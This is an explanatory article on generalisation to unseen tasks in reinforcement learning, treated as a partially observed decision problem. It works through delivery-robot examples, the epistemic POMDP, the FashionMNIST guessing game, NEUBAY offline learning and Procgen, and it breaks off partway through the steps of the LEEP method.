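# Generalisation to unseen tasks in reinforcement learning as a partially observed decision problem

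## Tasks, hidden information and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. For a long time, researchers trained and tested an agent on the same problem, such as a single Atari game. Generalisation to unseen tasks means doing well on new problems after practising on related ones. At the start of a new problem, the agent does not know exactly which problem it is in. It can treat the identity of the problem as hidden information, assign each possibility a probability, and revise the probabilities as it makes observations. The theory of acting under partial observation then applies, and the best behaviour can differ considerably from what would be best if the agent could observe everything.

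The example is a delivery robot. Its maker trains it in several office buildings and then sends it to buildings it has not seen, where it has to bring a parcel to the right room.

### One task and many

A task is one decision problem, here one building with one destination. The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the robot stands, whether it still holds the parcel), a set of actions (drive on, turn, call the lift), transition probabilities $T(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent sees the whole current state.

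A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

If the robot loses one point per minute and earns 20 for a delivery, a nine-minute delivery has a return of 11 (with $\gamma = 1$). The optimal policy has the highest expected return. In an MDP it can be memoryless, taking only the current observation as input, because the current state contains everything that matters for the future.

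Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, model a family of tasks as a contextual MDP, in which a context $c$ identifies each task. The full state is a pair $(s, c)$, and the context stays fixed during an episode because any transition to a pair with a different $c$ has probability zero. For the robot working in several buildings, $c$ covers the floor plan, the destination and perhaps how slippery the corridors are. The context may affect the transitions, the rewards, the starting position and what the sensors pick up, and only the set of actions stays the same across tasks. Contexts are drawn from a probability distribution $p(c)$, called the task distribution. Kirk and colleagues also give a medical example, in which each patient is a context because patients react differently to the same treatment. A policy that works for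 new patients generalises to new contexts.

The definition does not specify whether the agent can see $c$. A robot with a floor plan and a legible address label can see much of it. Most of what follows concerns agents that cannot, such as a robot whose label is smudged.

### The training sample and the generalisation gap

No maker can train a robot in every building. In the standard protocol, which Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set out in detail, the researcher draws $N$ tasks from the task distribution, trains on those, and then tests on fresh draws from the same distribution. (If the test tasks come from a different distribution there is task-distribution shift, a separate difficulty.) The generalisation gap compares the two results:

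$$\text{gap} = \text{average return on training tasks} - \text{average return on unseen tasks}$$

Kirk and colleagues recommend return on unseen tasks as the main measure, with the gap between training and test return as a supplement, because a policy that performs badly everywhere can have a small gap. Suppose that a robot has memorised turn-by-turn routes through 20 training buildings. It might average 15 points there and 3 in new buildings, a gap of 12, while a robot that drives about at random might average −30 in both, a gap of zero. Kirk and colleagues add that a buyer who needs assurance that performance will not fall far below the training results may prefer a method with a smaller gap to one with a somewhat better test score. That seems reasonable if the buyer's buildings differ from the test buildings, but if they are similar, the test score already indicates how well the robot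 will perform in them.

Even a large $N$ does not guarantee generalisation to new contexts. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct families of tasks where such generalisation is impossible without outside knowledge. For example, practice in a thousand buildings would not help an agent find room 214 in a new one if every building numbered its rooms at random, but a handful of buildings might be enough if they all numbered rooms floor by floor. Generalisation depends on structure that the tasks share, and researchers often leave their assumptions about that structure unstated.

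### Holding a belief about what is hidden

A partially observed MDP (POMDP) is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden from the agent. The agent receives an observation that depends on the state but need not reveal it, so past observations can contain useful information that the current one lacks. A contextual MDP with a hidden context is a special kind of POMDP in which the hidden part of the state stays fixed within each episode.

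The agent could in principle keep its whole history of actions and observations. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual alternative, which is to condense the history into a belief: a probability distribution over what is hidden, given everything seen so far. The belief before the first observation is the prior. For a hidden context, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into the new belief $b'$ after an observation $o$:

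$$b'(c) = \frac{P(o|c)\, b(c)}{\sum_{k} P(o|k)\, b(k)}$$

Here $P(o|c)$ is the probability of the observation if $c$ is the true context, given where the robot is and what it has just done. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible contexts $k$ and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Say that the robot with the smudged label stands in a hall with four cells, A to D, and that the destination (the goal) is equally likely to be in any of them. Each cell has probability 1/4. The robot visits A and finds it empty. If the goal were in A, the chance of finding A empty would be 0; if it were in B, C or D, the chance would be 1. The denominator is therefore

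$$0 \cdot \tfrac14 + 1 \cdot \tfrac14 + 1 \cdot \tfrac14 + 1 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$$

The new probability of A is 0, and B, C and D each have probability $\tfrac14 / \tfrac34 = \tfrac13$. These three probabilities have risen from 1/4 although the robot has not been near any of those cells. If the robot found a second cell empty, the probability of each of the remaining two would rise to 1/2.

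The rule also works with imperfect sensors. If the robot's camera misses a goal in view one time in five, the first line of the sum becomes $\tfrac15 \cdot \tfrac14$ instead of 0, the denominator becomes 0.8, cell A keeps a probability of about 0.06, and each of the others rises to about 0.31. The robot should then look in the other cells first but may have reason to return to A.

### Making the belief part of the state

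The agent cannot see the context, but it can compute its belief about the context at any moment, so the belief can be part of the state. The physical state and the belief together are called the hyper-state, and the Bayes-adaptive MDP is the decision problem over hyper-states. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) describes each step of this problem in two parts. First, the physical state changes, with transition probabilities averaged over the possible tasks, weighted by the belief. Then Bayes' rule updates the belief, which is deterministic given the observation. Rewards are also averaged under the belief.

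In the hall, the action "visit A" leads to a delivery with probability 1/4. With probability 3/4 it leads back to the hall with the belief (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The agent still does not know where the goal is, but it knows the probability of each outcome and what it would believe afterwards. The problem is therefore an MDP with known probabilities, which standard planning methods can solve, at least in principle.

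The same method covers unknown dynamics. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues show that, with finitely many states, a table of counts can represent the belief about transition probabilities. Suppose the robot starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for an unreliable lift. After three real successes and one real failure, the counts are four and two, so the lift's estimated chance of working is 4/6. These counts are the part of the hyper-state that changes with each ride.

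The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return when the hidden task comes from the prior:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim b_0}\left[\text{expected return of } \pi \text{ in task } M\right]$$

where $b_0$ is the prior over tasks $M$, and where $\pi$ may use the whole history. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) puts the relation to memory neatly: the policy depends on history in the original problem but only on the current hyper-state in the Bayes-adaptive one.

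Why take an average over tasks? Van Hee (1978), in a monograph on the control of Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities, observes that only in trivial situations is a single strategy best for every value of the unknown parameter. Going to A first is best if the goal is in A and wasteful otherwise. Some criterion has to settle the matter, and the Bayes criterion weights each possibility by its prior probability. (The main rival, the minimax criterion, looks only at the worst case, and van Hee thinks that it has odd implications.)

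To apply the criterion to the robot, suppose each visit to a cell takes one minute and ends back in the hall unless the robot finds the goal. A robot that knows the destination needs one minute. A robot that remembers which cells were empty and skips them needs 1, 2, 3 or 4 minutes with equal probability, or 2.5 on average. A memoryless robot cannot tell its second visit to the hall from its first, so the best it can do is pick a cell at random every time, which takes 4 minutes on average. If it always picked the same cell, it would never find the goal in three buildings out of four.

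Suppose the hall also has a floor plan that shows the destination and takes one minute to read. Reading it and then driving to the right cell takes 2 minutes, against 2.5 for the search, so the Bayes-optimal robot reads the plan. With three candidate cells left, both options take 2 minutes. With two left, searching is faster, at 1.5 minutes. The robot is in the same spot in all these cases, and only its belief differs. Reading the plan is never the right action for a robot that knows its task, whichever task it is, because the plan is useful only when the robot is uncertain.

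*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) states the general result that the Bayes-adaptive policy cannot have a higher expected return than the optimal policy for the known task. The two returns are equal when, for example, the prior puts all its probability on the true task.

This approach has two problems. First, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues find that when the transitions are unknown, the number of reachable hyper-states grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten physical states, any of which can follow any other, there may be up to a million different sequences after six steps. Second, the definition takes the prior as given, but an agent with $N$ training tasks has only that sample from which to learn what new tasks are like. If several environments fit the training data, the identity of the true one is also a hidden variable, which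 is the idea behind the epistemic POMDP.

### What the agent may do at test time

Researchers run three rather different tests under the heading of generalisation, and it is easy to mix them up.

In zero-shot testing, the agent gets one episode in the new task and no retraining. *Explore-Go* (2024), a paper on how exploration during training affects generalisation, uses this setting and allows no fine-tuning or adaptation period. Kirk and colleagues explicitly allow zero-shot policies to use the history of the episode, so a robot that crosses off empty cells during its only delivery still counts as a zero-shot agent.

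A second kind of test gives the agent several episodes in the same task and lets it carry its memory from one to the next. The robot goes back to the entrance after each delivery but keeps its belief about the building. Zintgraf and colleagues extend the horizon to cover all the episodes. If an episode lasts $H$ steps and the agent has $N$ episodes (here $N$ is not the number of training tasks), the policy should maximise return over all $N \times H$ steps. The network's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change.

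The length of the horizon can change the best first move. Suppose the known route takes 10 minutes, and an unmarked door has a 1/4 chance of opening onto a shortcut that reduces the trip to 4 minutes. If the door doesn't open, the trip takes 14 minutes. Trying the door therefore takes 11.5 minutes on average, so for a single delivery the robot should take the known route. But once the robot knows whether the door opens, each later delivery takes 8.5 minutes on average. Over two deliveries, both choices average 20 minutes in total. Over three, trying the door is better, with an average total of 28.5 minutes against 30.

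The remaining kind of test allows further training. The best-known example is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps, small corrections computed from data in the new task, produce a good policy. In the scheme that Hoppmann and Scholz describe, the agent first collects some episodes and updates its weights, and is then scored on further episodes with the weights fixed. If the practice run doesn't count towards the score, the robot should now try the door even when only one scored delivery follows, since 8.5 minutes beats 10. An agent can also score well under this procedure even if its first delivery is very poor.

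Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, usually over several test episodes or weight updates. Researchers comparing its results with zero-shot scores need to check how much experience each agent had in the test task and whether the return from that experience counted towards its score.

### Where the formalism comes from

Most of these ideas are decades older than deep learning. Van Hee credits Richard Bellman with the first attempts at the problem, and with observing in 1961 that a decision problem with an unknown transition law becomes one with a known law once the state includes a probability distribution over the unknown parameter. Silver's doctoral thesis, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), gave an early Bayesian treatment. Martin followed with a book, *Bayesian Decision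 Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), which grew out of a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Exact solutions were difficult to compute from the start. According to van Hee, Martin's examples with only two states and two actions already took a great deal of computing time, and a later study regarded four states and two actions as moderate in size. In 1996, Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* still described the exact problem as intractable in general and proposed an approximation. Duff's dissertation *Optimal learning* (2002) is about computational procedures for what its subtitle calls Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes, and later authors cite it for the model under that name. Even with faster computers, Zintgraf and colleagues call the exact solution "hopelessly intractable for most interesting problems", so they train a neural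 network to approximate the belief.

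## Guessing the label of an unseen image

An agent can lack information even when it sees its task perfectly, because it has learned from too few examples. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with a guessing game in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. At the start of each episode, the agent receives a picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images with ten labels, such as T-shirt and coat. It then guesses the picture's label until it is right. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of wrong guesses.

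Each picture with its correct label is one task, and the picture is the context. The agent sees the picture, which determines the label, so the game is an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy chooses the correct label immediately and needs no memory.

### Why the agent repeats its mistake

Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm. DQN trains a neural network to estimate the return from taking each action now and acting optimally afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation for the results, they pre-filled the agent's store of past experience with every possible guess for every training picture. They also stopped each episode after 20 guesses.

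For a training picture, the correct estimates are 0 for the right label and −1 for each of the nine others, since an agent that guesses wrong once would name the right label next. For a new picture, the network sometimes gives the highest estimate to a wrong label. The agent names that label, loses a point and gets the same picture back. The same input produces the same estimates, so the agent repeats its guess until it reaches the limit of 20. The network's estimate for a wrong guess is about −1, which would be correct if a right guess followed, but the actual return is −20.

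Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two variants. One follows DQN for the first guess and, if that fails, picks at random from all ten labels until it is right. The other uses an image classifier trained on the same pictures and guesses labels from most to least probable. All three have the same return on the training pictures, but plain DQN does worse than both variants on the test pictures.

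Under the rules of the game, plain DQN loses 20 points when its first guess is wrong. The variant that guesses at random loses 8.8 on average in that case, given the limit of 20 guesses. The variant that eliminates labels loses at most 9, and only 1 if its second guess is right. If the first guess were wrong for one picture in ten, plain DQN would lose an average of 2 points per picture and the random variant 0.88.

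An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem because it guesses only once per image, and its best guess is the most likely label. In the game, the agent also needs a good policy for what to do after a wrong guess, but its training doesn't reward learning one.

The experiment shows that better policies exist, but not that an agent would learn them, because the researchers wrote the two recovery rules by hand. Giving the agent a memory would not be enough for it to learn them. Once an agent knows all the training labels, it gets the maximum return of 0 on the training images, whatever it would do after a wrong guess. It might learn some useful habits early in training, while it still makes mistakes, but its final training score would be the same whether it rules out labels after wrong guesses or repeats them.

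The same failure occurs in mazes that the agent sees from above, as Ghosh (2021) describes in *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, an article that presents the same work to a wider audience. The whole maze is visible, so a memoryless policy can be optimal. But if the agent misjudges an unfamiliar maze and runs into a wall, its position and view stay the same, so it runs into the wall again.

### The environment as the hidden variable

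Many labelling rules fit the 10,000 training pictures but may label other pictures differently, and the agent does not know which rule is correct. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as partial observability.

Let $M$ be an environment, meaning a contextual MDP with all its contexts. In the game, $M$ is a rule that assigns a label to every possible picture. The agent starts with a prior $P(M)$ over environments and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the training data $D$. It enters a test episode with the resulting belief $P(M|D)$.

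The epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge) is the following problem. At the start of each episode, nature draws an environment $M$ from $P(M|D)$ and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The agent is not told which one it is. The parts of the POMDP are:

- The state is a pair $(M, s)$, where $s$ is the ordinary state inside $M$.
- The observation is $s$ alone.
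- The probability of starting in $(M, s_0)$ is $P(M|D)\,\rho_M(s_0)$, where $\rho_M$ is the distribution of starting states in $M$.
- The reward for action $a$ is $r_M(s,a)$, the reward that $M$ gives.
- The transition probabilities are those of $M$, and $M$ itself never changes:

$$T^{\text{po}}\big((M', s') \,|\, (M, s), a\big) = \begin{cases} T_M(s'|s,a) & \text{if } M' = M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

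Write $J_M(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $J_{\text{po}}(\pi)$ for its expected return in the epistemic POMDP. Proposition 5.1 of the paper connects this problem with generalisation:

$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi) \,|\, D\right]$$

The right-hand side is the expected test-time return given the training data. A policy that is optimal in the epistemic POMDP is therefore Bayes-optimal for generalisation, provided the prior is well specified, meaning that the true environment is drawn from $P(M)$. The two sides are equal by definition, because each is the average return from drawing an environment from $P(M|D)$ and running the policy in it for one episode. The proposition is useful because it lets us apply known results about POMDPs to generalisation. In particular, the best policy for a POMDP generally needs memory, and the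 best memoryless policy may have to be random.

Unlike the robot in the hall with four cells, which could not see its context (the destination), the agent in the guessing game can see its context (the picture). As Ghosh and colleagues emphasise, it cannot observe how the environment will behave in that context, that is, which label the game will accept. The hidden $M$ is the whole family of contexts and the rule that links them, not any single context. The delivery robot would be in the same position if it could read the label "room 214" perfectly but had two theories about what the 2 stands for, both of which fit all its training buildings.

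With enough labelled pictures, only one labelling rule remains plausible, and the epistemic POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent usually isn't told which task was sampled, so it can remain uncertain however much it trains. For example, a robot that had practised in every building in the world would still have to search for its destination if the label was smudged.

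### What each way of guessing costs

Suppose the agent assigns a new picture probability 0.9 of being a T-shirt and 0.1 of being a coat, and that nine in ten pictures like this one are in fact T-shirts. There is no discounting, so a policy's expected loss is its expected number of wrong guesses.

An agent with memory should guess "T-shirt" first and "coat" if that fails. It makes one wrong guess with probability 0.1 and none otherwise, so it makes 0.1 wrong guesses on average. With more labels, the agent should guess them from most to least probable. If the label in position $k$ is correct, the agent makes $k-1$ wrong guesses before reaching it, so whenever a less likely label comes directly before a more likely one, swapping them lowers the average.

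A memoryless agent sees the same picture every time and has to use the same probabilities for every guess. Let $p_y$ be the belief that label $y$ is right and $q_y$ the probability that the agent names it. If $y$ is right, the agent needs $1/q_y$ guesses on average, of which $1/q_y - 1$ are wrong. Averaging over the belief gives the cost

$$C(q) = \sum_y p_y\left(\frac{1}{q_y} - 1\right) = \sum_y \frac{p_y}{q_y} - 1$$

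To find the best $q$, consider moving a tiny amount of probability $\delta$ to label $y$ from some other label. This lowers the term for $y$ by about $\delta\, p_y/q_y^2$ and raises the other label's term by the corresponding amount. At the minimum no such move can help, so $p_y/q_y^2$ has to be the same for all labels. It follows that

$$q_y = \frac{\sqrt{p_y}}{\sum_k \sqrt{p_k}}, \qquad C_{\min} = \Big(\sum_y \sqrt{p_y}\Big)^2 - 1$$

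The square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the best memoryless agent guesses "T-shirt" with probability 0.75 and "coat" with probability 0.25. It makes $0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 - 1 = 0.6$ wrong guesses on average, six times as many as elimination.

An agent that names each label with the probability it believes that label is right, here 0.9 and 0.1, does no better on average than one that ignores its belief and picks labels uniformly at random. Every term $p_y/q_y$ is then 1, so the expected number of wrong guesses is the number of labels minus 1. This is 1 for two labels and 9 for ten, the same as for random guessing. The agent that follows its belief names an unlikely label so rarely that, when that label is right, the delay cancels the gain on other images.

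Finally, the agent can repeat the likelier label, as DQN does. With probability 0.1 it is wrong for ever. Without discounting the cost is infinite, and with a discount factor $\gamma$ it is

$$0.1 \times (1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to 10. The discount hardly affects the other figures. The figure for elimination is still 0.1, and the figure for guessing with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 falls from 0.6 to 0.59.

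An agent without memory is sometimes right to repeat the likelier label. At $\gamma = 0$ only the first guess counts, as in ordinary classification, and always saying "T-shirt" has a cost of 0.1, against 0.3 for the mixture of 0.75 and 0.25. If an agent that always says "T-shirt" moves a small probability $\delta$ to "coat", this adds $0.9\,\delta$ to the discounted cost and saves $0.1\,\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two are equal at $\gamma = 2/3$. Below that value the memoryless agent should always name the likelier label, and above it some randomness helps. The standard policy is therefore so poor because many more guesses may follow the first.

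### When optimal policies are poor guides

Solving the plausible environments one at a time and then following whichever solution is right most often can fail badly. By Proposition B.1, for any $\epsilon > 0$ there are beliefs under which a policy is optimal with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ but has a lower expected return than choosing actions at random.

The proof uses two environments and two actions, "stay" and "switch". "Stay" always earns 0. Suppose that "switch" earns 1 per step in environment A, which has probability 0.99, and loses 199 per step in environment B, which has probability 0.01. Always switching is optimal in A, and so with probability 0.99, but its average reward is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1$ per step. Choosing at random averages −0.5 per step, and always staying earns 0. Picking the action that is most likely to be optimal can therefore do worse than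 choosing at random, because it ignores the size of the losses when that action is wrong.

Proposition B.2 makes the stronger claim that the best memoryless policy may consist entirely of actions that are optimal in none of the plausible environments. Suppose A and B are now equally likely and there are two switches. Switch 1 earns 1 in A and loses 2 in B, while switch 2 loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B. An agent that knew the environment would always use the switch that earns 1. A memoryless agent that doesn't know the environment would lose 0.5 per step on average with either switch, so it should stay, which is never the best action in A or in B. No combination of the two optimal policies would produce this behaviour, because neither ever stays.

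Both examples change considerably if the agent has a memory and can see its rewards. In the example with two switches, it could try one, observe whether it gained 1 or lost 2, and use the right switch from then on. The trial loses 0.5 on average, but the strategy's total expected return is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/3. In the example with a 0.01 chance of disaster, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ could switch once and continue only if that went well, for an expected return of about $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 199 \approx 97$. These examples therefore support observing outcomes more than they support caution. However, even an agent with memory cannot recover if the first bad outcome ends the episode or breaks the robot.

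The broader claim, that good behaviour under uncertainty can include actions that are never best under certainty, also holds for agents with memory. The robot in the hall had a memory and still did best to read the floor plan first. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can peek through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that unambiguously shows the right enclosure. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so peeking is never optimal there. But in a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it should peek. With more training zoos its reading would improve, and at 95% the map would become the better choice.

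Because the best memoryless policy is often random, adding some randomness everywhere might be enough. Researchers already train agents this way, usually with entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of actions unpredictable. In the guessing game, this can produce exactly the optimal policy. Proposition B.3, which builds on earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine, considers an agent that gets a reward $r_k$ for naming label $k$, after which the episode ends, plus the entropy bonus. Its best policy names $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_k}$. By the square-root rule, the same policy is optimal in the guessing game for a belief proportional to $e^{2r_k}$. For example, rewards that lead to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 correspond to a belief of 0.9 and 0.1.

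This depends on the amount of randomness matching the agent's uncertainty, and Proposition B.4 shows what can happen when it doesn't. Suppose, for example, that a robot in a building passes ten junctions in a row and turns left or right at each. The goal is at the far left end in one plausible environment and at the far right end in the other, and the two environments are equally likely. If the robot arrives anywhere else, it has to start again. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first junction and then keeps turning the same way, so each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2.

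Now let the robot take a wrong turn one time in ten at each later junction, because its training rewarded randomness everywhere. The chance of success per attempt falls to $0.5 \times 0.9^9$, or about 0.19. With 50 junctions it would be about 0.003. A robot with no randomness at all also fails, because it always goes to the same end and never finds the goal in one of the two environments. It needs to be random at the first junction, where it is uncertain, and consistent at all the others. (A robot with memory would try one end and then the other, and would need at most two attempts.)

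### What the argument needs

Proposition 5.1 relies on the prior being accurate. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to T-shirt and 0.1 to coat, but the two are equally common among such pictures. The square-root policy then makes $0.5/0.75 + 0.5/0.25 - 1$, or about 1.67, wrong guesses on average, which is worse than tossing a coin. Elimination averages 0.5, the best possible. It uses the belief only to order the labels, so it tolerates a good deal of overconfidence (wrong priors can do more harm in bandit problems, where the agent may stop exploring too early). This tolerance supports the FashionMNIST experiment, in which the probabilities come from an ordinary classifier rather than an exact application of Bayes' rule.

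The theory adds little when the uncertainty does not affect what the agent should do. Ghosh notes that if all plausible labelling rules agree on a picture, the agent can name that label, and nothing relevant is hidden. More generally, if one policy is optimal in every plausible environment, a standard algorithm can find it, and the agent can follow it without knowing which environment it is in. This may well be true of many easy test cases. For example, a delivery robot that always has to leave the lift and drive straight ahead does not need to know the layout of the rest of the building. But being optimal in nearly every environment is not enough unless the losses in the remaining ones are limited, as the example with the 0.01 chance of disaster shows.

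The advantage also depends on the rules of the task. Elimination helps more when the agent gets feedback after each guess, can guess again, and suffers no lasting harm from a wrong guess. An agent with only one guess would gain nothing from memory.

In practice, nobody can list all the labelling rules that fit 10,000 pictures and assign each a probability, let alone do the same for all the worlds that fit a robot's experience. Ghosh and colleagues therefore approximate the belief with a small ensemble of policies. They call this method LEEP and test it on video games.

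### Learning from a fixed dataset

The same reasoning applies to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot practise and has to learn from recordings of what others did. The recordings show what happens after only some actions in some situations, so again many environments fit the data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026, first released in December 2025), Ni, Derman and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Ghosh and others with first treating offline learning as an epistemic POMDP. They also develop their own method, NEUBAY.

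Most offline methods are conservative, meaning they discourage the agent from taking actions that the data do not cover. A purely conservative agent follows the minimax criterion and prepares for the worst environment that fits the data, whereas a Bayesian agent maximises its average return over its belief about the environment.

Ni and colleagues begin with a gambler who has 100 pulls on a two-armed machine. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.5, and all the recorded data come from it, so nothing is known about the other. A conservative agent, one with a large enough penalty for uncertainty, always pulls the familiar arm. The Bayesian agent tries the unknown arm for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. In their tests, the Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the conservative one when the unknown arm was worse and much more when it was better. As a rough illustration, suppose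 ten trial pulls were enough to decide correctly. The Bayesian agent would average 80 if the unknown arm paid with probability 0.8 and 47 if it paid with probability 0.2, while the conservative agent would average 50 in both cases.

NEUBAY applies this to simulated robots, in four steps:

1. It trains 100 neural networks on the recorded data. Each predicts the next state and the reward, and the collection stands in for the belief $P(M|D)$.
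2. It picks one network at random and lets the agent act in the imagined world that this network generates, starting from a point in the recorded data. The same network stays in use for the whole imagined run, just as $M$ stays fixed in the epistemic POMDP. Many earlier methods switch networks at every step.
3. It trains an agent with memory, which receives the full history and can therefore work out during the run what kind of world it is in.
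4. It ends the run when the networks disagree with each other more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

The procedure resembles meta-reinforcement learning, with the 100 networks as training tasks. Ni and colleagues stress that in meta-reinforcement learning the distribution over tasks is given, whereas here there is one true environment and the tasks vary only because the agent is uncertain about it.

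Long imagined runs turned out to be essential. At the end of a run, the agent estimates the remaining return, and such estimates are often much too high for unfamiliar situations. After $H$ steps, the estimate has weight $\gamma^H$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.13 after 200, so a long run relies much less on the estimate. In most tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of the runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the dataset. When Ni and colleagues ended runs at the 90th percentile of disagreement instead of the maximum, the average score on the largest group of datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

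NEUBAY was tested on 33 datasets. The table compares its average normalised scores (higher is better) with the best average among the competing methods. In the last two rows, the comparison includes only competing methods that also learn a model of the world.

| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, the same robots with narrower data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
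| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a walking robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest score so far on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Its average score was below the best competitor's in every group, and far below in the mazes. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 that recorded a narrow range of behaviour. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from the gambling example.

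Ni and colleagues suggest that the weakness on narrow data may come from a poor approximation of the belief. If so, the condition in Proposition 5.1 fails in practice, because 100 networks trained on the same few situations may not represent everything that could be true elsewhere. On one narrow dataset, recordings of a hopping robot of medium skill, adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. But across the D4RL group, small penalties barely changed the average score, and the largest reduced it from 80.1 to 57.4.

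They also tested the claim that the agent needs memory by comparing it with an otherwise similar agent that saw only the current state. The memoryless agent scored 75.8 on the D4RL group, against 80.1 with memory. On the tasks where any version scored above zero, it scored 36.4 against 42.2 on the three Adroit tasks and 1.3 against 43.2 on the four maze tasks. On the NeoRL group it did slightly better than the agent with memory, at 66.8 against 64.7. Memory made a very large difference in the mazes and a modest one elsewhere. This fits the theory reasonably well, since memory should matter only where the agent can learn something during the episode that changes what it should do.

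For all the NEUBAY scores, Ni and colleagues chose two settings separately for each dataset by testing them in the true environment. This is usual in the field, and the developers of the competing methods did the same, so the comparison between methods is probably fair. But someone who had only the recordings could not choose the settings this way and should expect lower scores.

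## Video games with 200 training levels

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP, their approximate solution to the epistemic POMDP, on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built these games to measure generalisation (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program generates each level from a random seed, which determines the layout, background and object positions, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Each level is a task, and the seed is its context. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions.

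Four of the games are especially important here. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Heist also takes place in a maze, but the player has to collect coloured keys and open locks to reach a gem. In BigFish, the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In Dodgeball, the player throws balls at enemies in a room where touching a wall ends the game.

The image in Maze and Heist shows the whole maze, so an agent that could read it perfectly would need no memory. Cobbe and colleagues designed all 16 games to require little memory, and agents with and without memory scored about the same. An agent's uncertainty in a new level is mostly due to not having learned enough, as in the guessing game with clothing images.

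### How many levels close the gap

Procgen has an easy and a hard version. For the easy version, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then testing on the full distribution of levels. For the hard version they recommend 500 levels and 200 million steps.

They also varied the number of levels in the hard version from 100 to 100,000. The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes small updates to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) gives a similar figure of over 10,000 for Procgen, but only 1,000 for MiniGrid, a set of simpler grid worlds with less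 variety.

In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number improved the training score too. This is unusual, since a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think a varied set of levels works as a kind of curriculum, where learning on some levels helps the agent with others.

In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order and restarted from the first level after each failure. They became competent at the first several levels. When Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

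### LEEP step by step

LEEP stands for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. It trains several policies on overlapping sets of levels and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. It has four steps:

1. Draw levels at random from the 200 training levels, with replacement, to make a new training set. Do this four times. If each set has 200 draws, it contains about 127 different levels, some of them more than once. Each set defines an environment $M_i$, and the four environments stand in for the belief $P(M|D)$.
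2. Train four policies with PPO, each on its own set.
3. During training, penalise each policy for differing from the combined policy defined in step 4.
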